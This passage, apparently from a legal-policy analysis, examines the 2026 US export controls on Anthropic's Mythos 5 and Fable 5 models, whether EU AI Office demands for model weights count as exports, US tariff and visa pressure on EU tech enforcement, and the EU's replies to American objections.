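The department relaxed the controls on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it withdrew them for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a model ends up with the wrong people. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right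 to change the licence requirements again.

Under the order, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access to Mythos, while some early American testers, including Cisco, kept theirs, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission responded that measures against the risks of advanced AI should not discriminate against partners. Virkkunen added that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (Xinhua, 2026).

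ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The date of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) suggests that access came more than two months after the controls ended, so the controls cannot explain the whole delay. Still, the episode is the clearest case so far of a government preventing an EU body from examining a frontier model. Anthropic had not refused anything, and ENISA had no legal right to the access it lost. The American letter would also have stopped the same access if the Commission had obtained it with a formal decision under Article 92.

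### Whether US export controls cover a demand for weights

The best legal arguments against the June letter would do little to help the AI Office obtain a model's weights. Those arguments distinguish using a model from receiving the technology behind it. The weights are that technology, and Harvard Law Review concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a "release", which the export rules do cover.

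US law treats the release of technology to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens in the United States. If a Belgian official examined source code or weights in San Francisco, the law would treat this much as if the developer had sent the technology to Belgium. Holding a supervised session on the developer's own premises would address many worries about theft, but the export rules would still apply.

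But most exports to the EU do not need a licence. Whether one is needed depends on the technology, destination and recipient. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a control category for the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. With that category gone and the June letter withdrawn, no publicly known general rule in December 2026 required a licence to show a commercial model's weights to EU officials.

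| What the Commission asks for | Is it an export under US rules? | Is a licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policies and risk assessments | Mostly not | Generally not |
| Use of the model through an API | Doubtful | No known requirement |
| A copy of the weights in Brussels | Probably | No known requirement |
| An EU official's inspection of the weights in California | Probably | No known requirement |
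| A US citizen's inspection of the weights in California | No | No |
| Weights that the developer has published | No, they fall outside the rules | No |

The middle rows could change within hours. "Is informed" letters are confidential and need no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the June letter also hadn't needed a review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). If the Commission demanded the weights of an OpenAI model by 9 November, the Commerce Department could send OpenAI a letter on 8 November. The department would probably need to rely on the provision for new technology, because the provision on Russian and Chinese military intelligence would be hard to apply to EU officials.

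The Commission could reduce this risk by appointing an American expert. The rule on releases inside the United States applies only to foreign nationals, so a US citizen could examine the weights in California without any export. The expert could tell the Commission whether the safeguards were easy to remove, leaving out technical details that might need a licence. METR, which already works for the Commission, is based in Berkeley, though it would have to choose staff by nationality. The Commission might also be reluctant to rely on evaluators whom the US government could pressure.

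Some test results are harder for the AI Office to obtain than model weights. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Details of such tests may be classified, and disclosing classified nuclear information to a foreign official without authorisation can be a crime. A developer could lawfully tell the AI Office that it had run the tests, and perhaps describe their general outcome, but could not share everything it had learned.

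If the US government did forbid access, the Commission would have to decide whether to punish the developer. A fine would be difficult to defend if the developer had applied for a licence and been refused. A market restriction would be easier to defend because it does not depend on fault, and the model would be just as untested whether the developer was unwilling or unable to provide access. The Commission could also request more limited access, such as an API without the usual filters. It could answer many safety questions that way, and the case for calling such access an export is much weaker.

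### Tariffs and visa bans

Most American pressure on EU technology law has so far not barred companies from complying with it. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum on what it called "overseas extortion" and unfair fines against American companies. Under it, the administration will consider tariffs and other responses when foreign governments tax, fine or regulate these companies in ways it sees as unfair, but the memorandum does not tell companies to ignore foreign regulators.

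In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and rules that discriminated against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change course. They included SAP, Spotify and Mistral, the EU's leading developer of general-purpose models.

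A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as a commissioner. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The bans were about speech on social media, but an official who signs a decision against an American AI developer now has to consider that the United States could deny them a visa.

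American officials have criticised AI rules too, though less often than the rules for platforms. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the code three months later. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI. His point was broader than the AI Act, which is EU law and not a treaty.

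A US tariff threat puts pressure on the Commission, which also runs the EU's trade policy, but it gives the developer no legal excuse. OpenAI, for example, could not justify withholding a document in court by citing the threat. In September 2025 the press reported that the Commission had held back a fine on Google while it waited for the United States to cut car tariffs. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response, and the Commission fined X three months after that. On this evidence, threats can delay a decision and perhaps reduce a fine, but they have not made the Commission abandon enforcement.

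The public record leaves out cases the Commission never opened, and foreign pressure may have its greatest effect there. An official who expects a trade dispute can ask for documents instead of model weights, or wait until after a summit, and no outsider would know why.

Tariff threats have also become harder to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. New tariffs over the AI Act would probably have to rely on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. The EU could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets it restrict trade with a country that uses economic threats to change EU policy. The EU had never used the instrument as of May 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

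### The American objections and the EU's reply

The American complaint is that the EU's heaviest technology rules are discriminatory because most of the companies facing them are American. Most providers of models with systemic risk are American, and the largest possible fines would also fall on American companies because fines depend on worldwide turnover. The EU replies that the thresholds are the same for everyone. The French company Mistral has the same duties for a model above the compute threshold, and the AI Office has sent binding requests to Chinese companies.

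The reply is convincing on the law's wording. It will be less convincing if the first formal proceedings are against OpenAI and Anthropic alone, as Bloomberg's sources expect. The Commission could then cite the incidents that both companies disclosed, but the reply would be stronger if the Commission could also show that it had asked Mistral and the Chinese laboratories equally hard questions.

The risk of the weights being stolen is a more serious objection, and American officials would expect China to be among the first to try to steal the Commission's copy. If the Commission is careless, the confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the AI Act give the developer a legal claim, but a court can't get the stolen weights back.

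This is a good reason for the Commission to examine weights only on the developer's own machines, but it does little to justify the developer withholding safety documents or an API. American developers also don't treat every foreign government as a danger. Anthropic says it worked for weeks with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before release, though this cooperation was voluntary.

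Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Medicine and aircraft regulators routinely see information that manufacturers hide from competitors. Article 78 expressly protects trade secrets and source code, EU officials must keep information confidential even after they leave their jobs, and a company can sue the EU for damages if a leak harms it. Outside experts are a greater concern because many of them work, or hope to work, for other developers.

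The June letter has also weakened Washington's position. The US government took a commercial model away from users around the world with about 90 minutes' notice and few published reasons, so it can hardly object in principle when another government claims a power to restrict models on safety grounds. In its statement on the letter, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the legal process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The AI Act's procedure, with written reasons, time to comment and a right to go to court, fits that description better than the letter did. The Commission might cite Anthropic's statement if it ever asks the company to withdraw a model.
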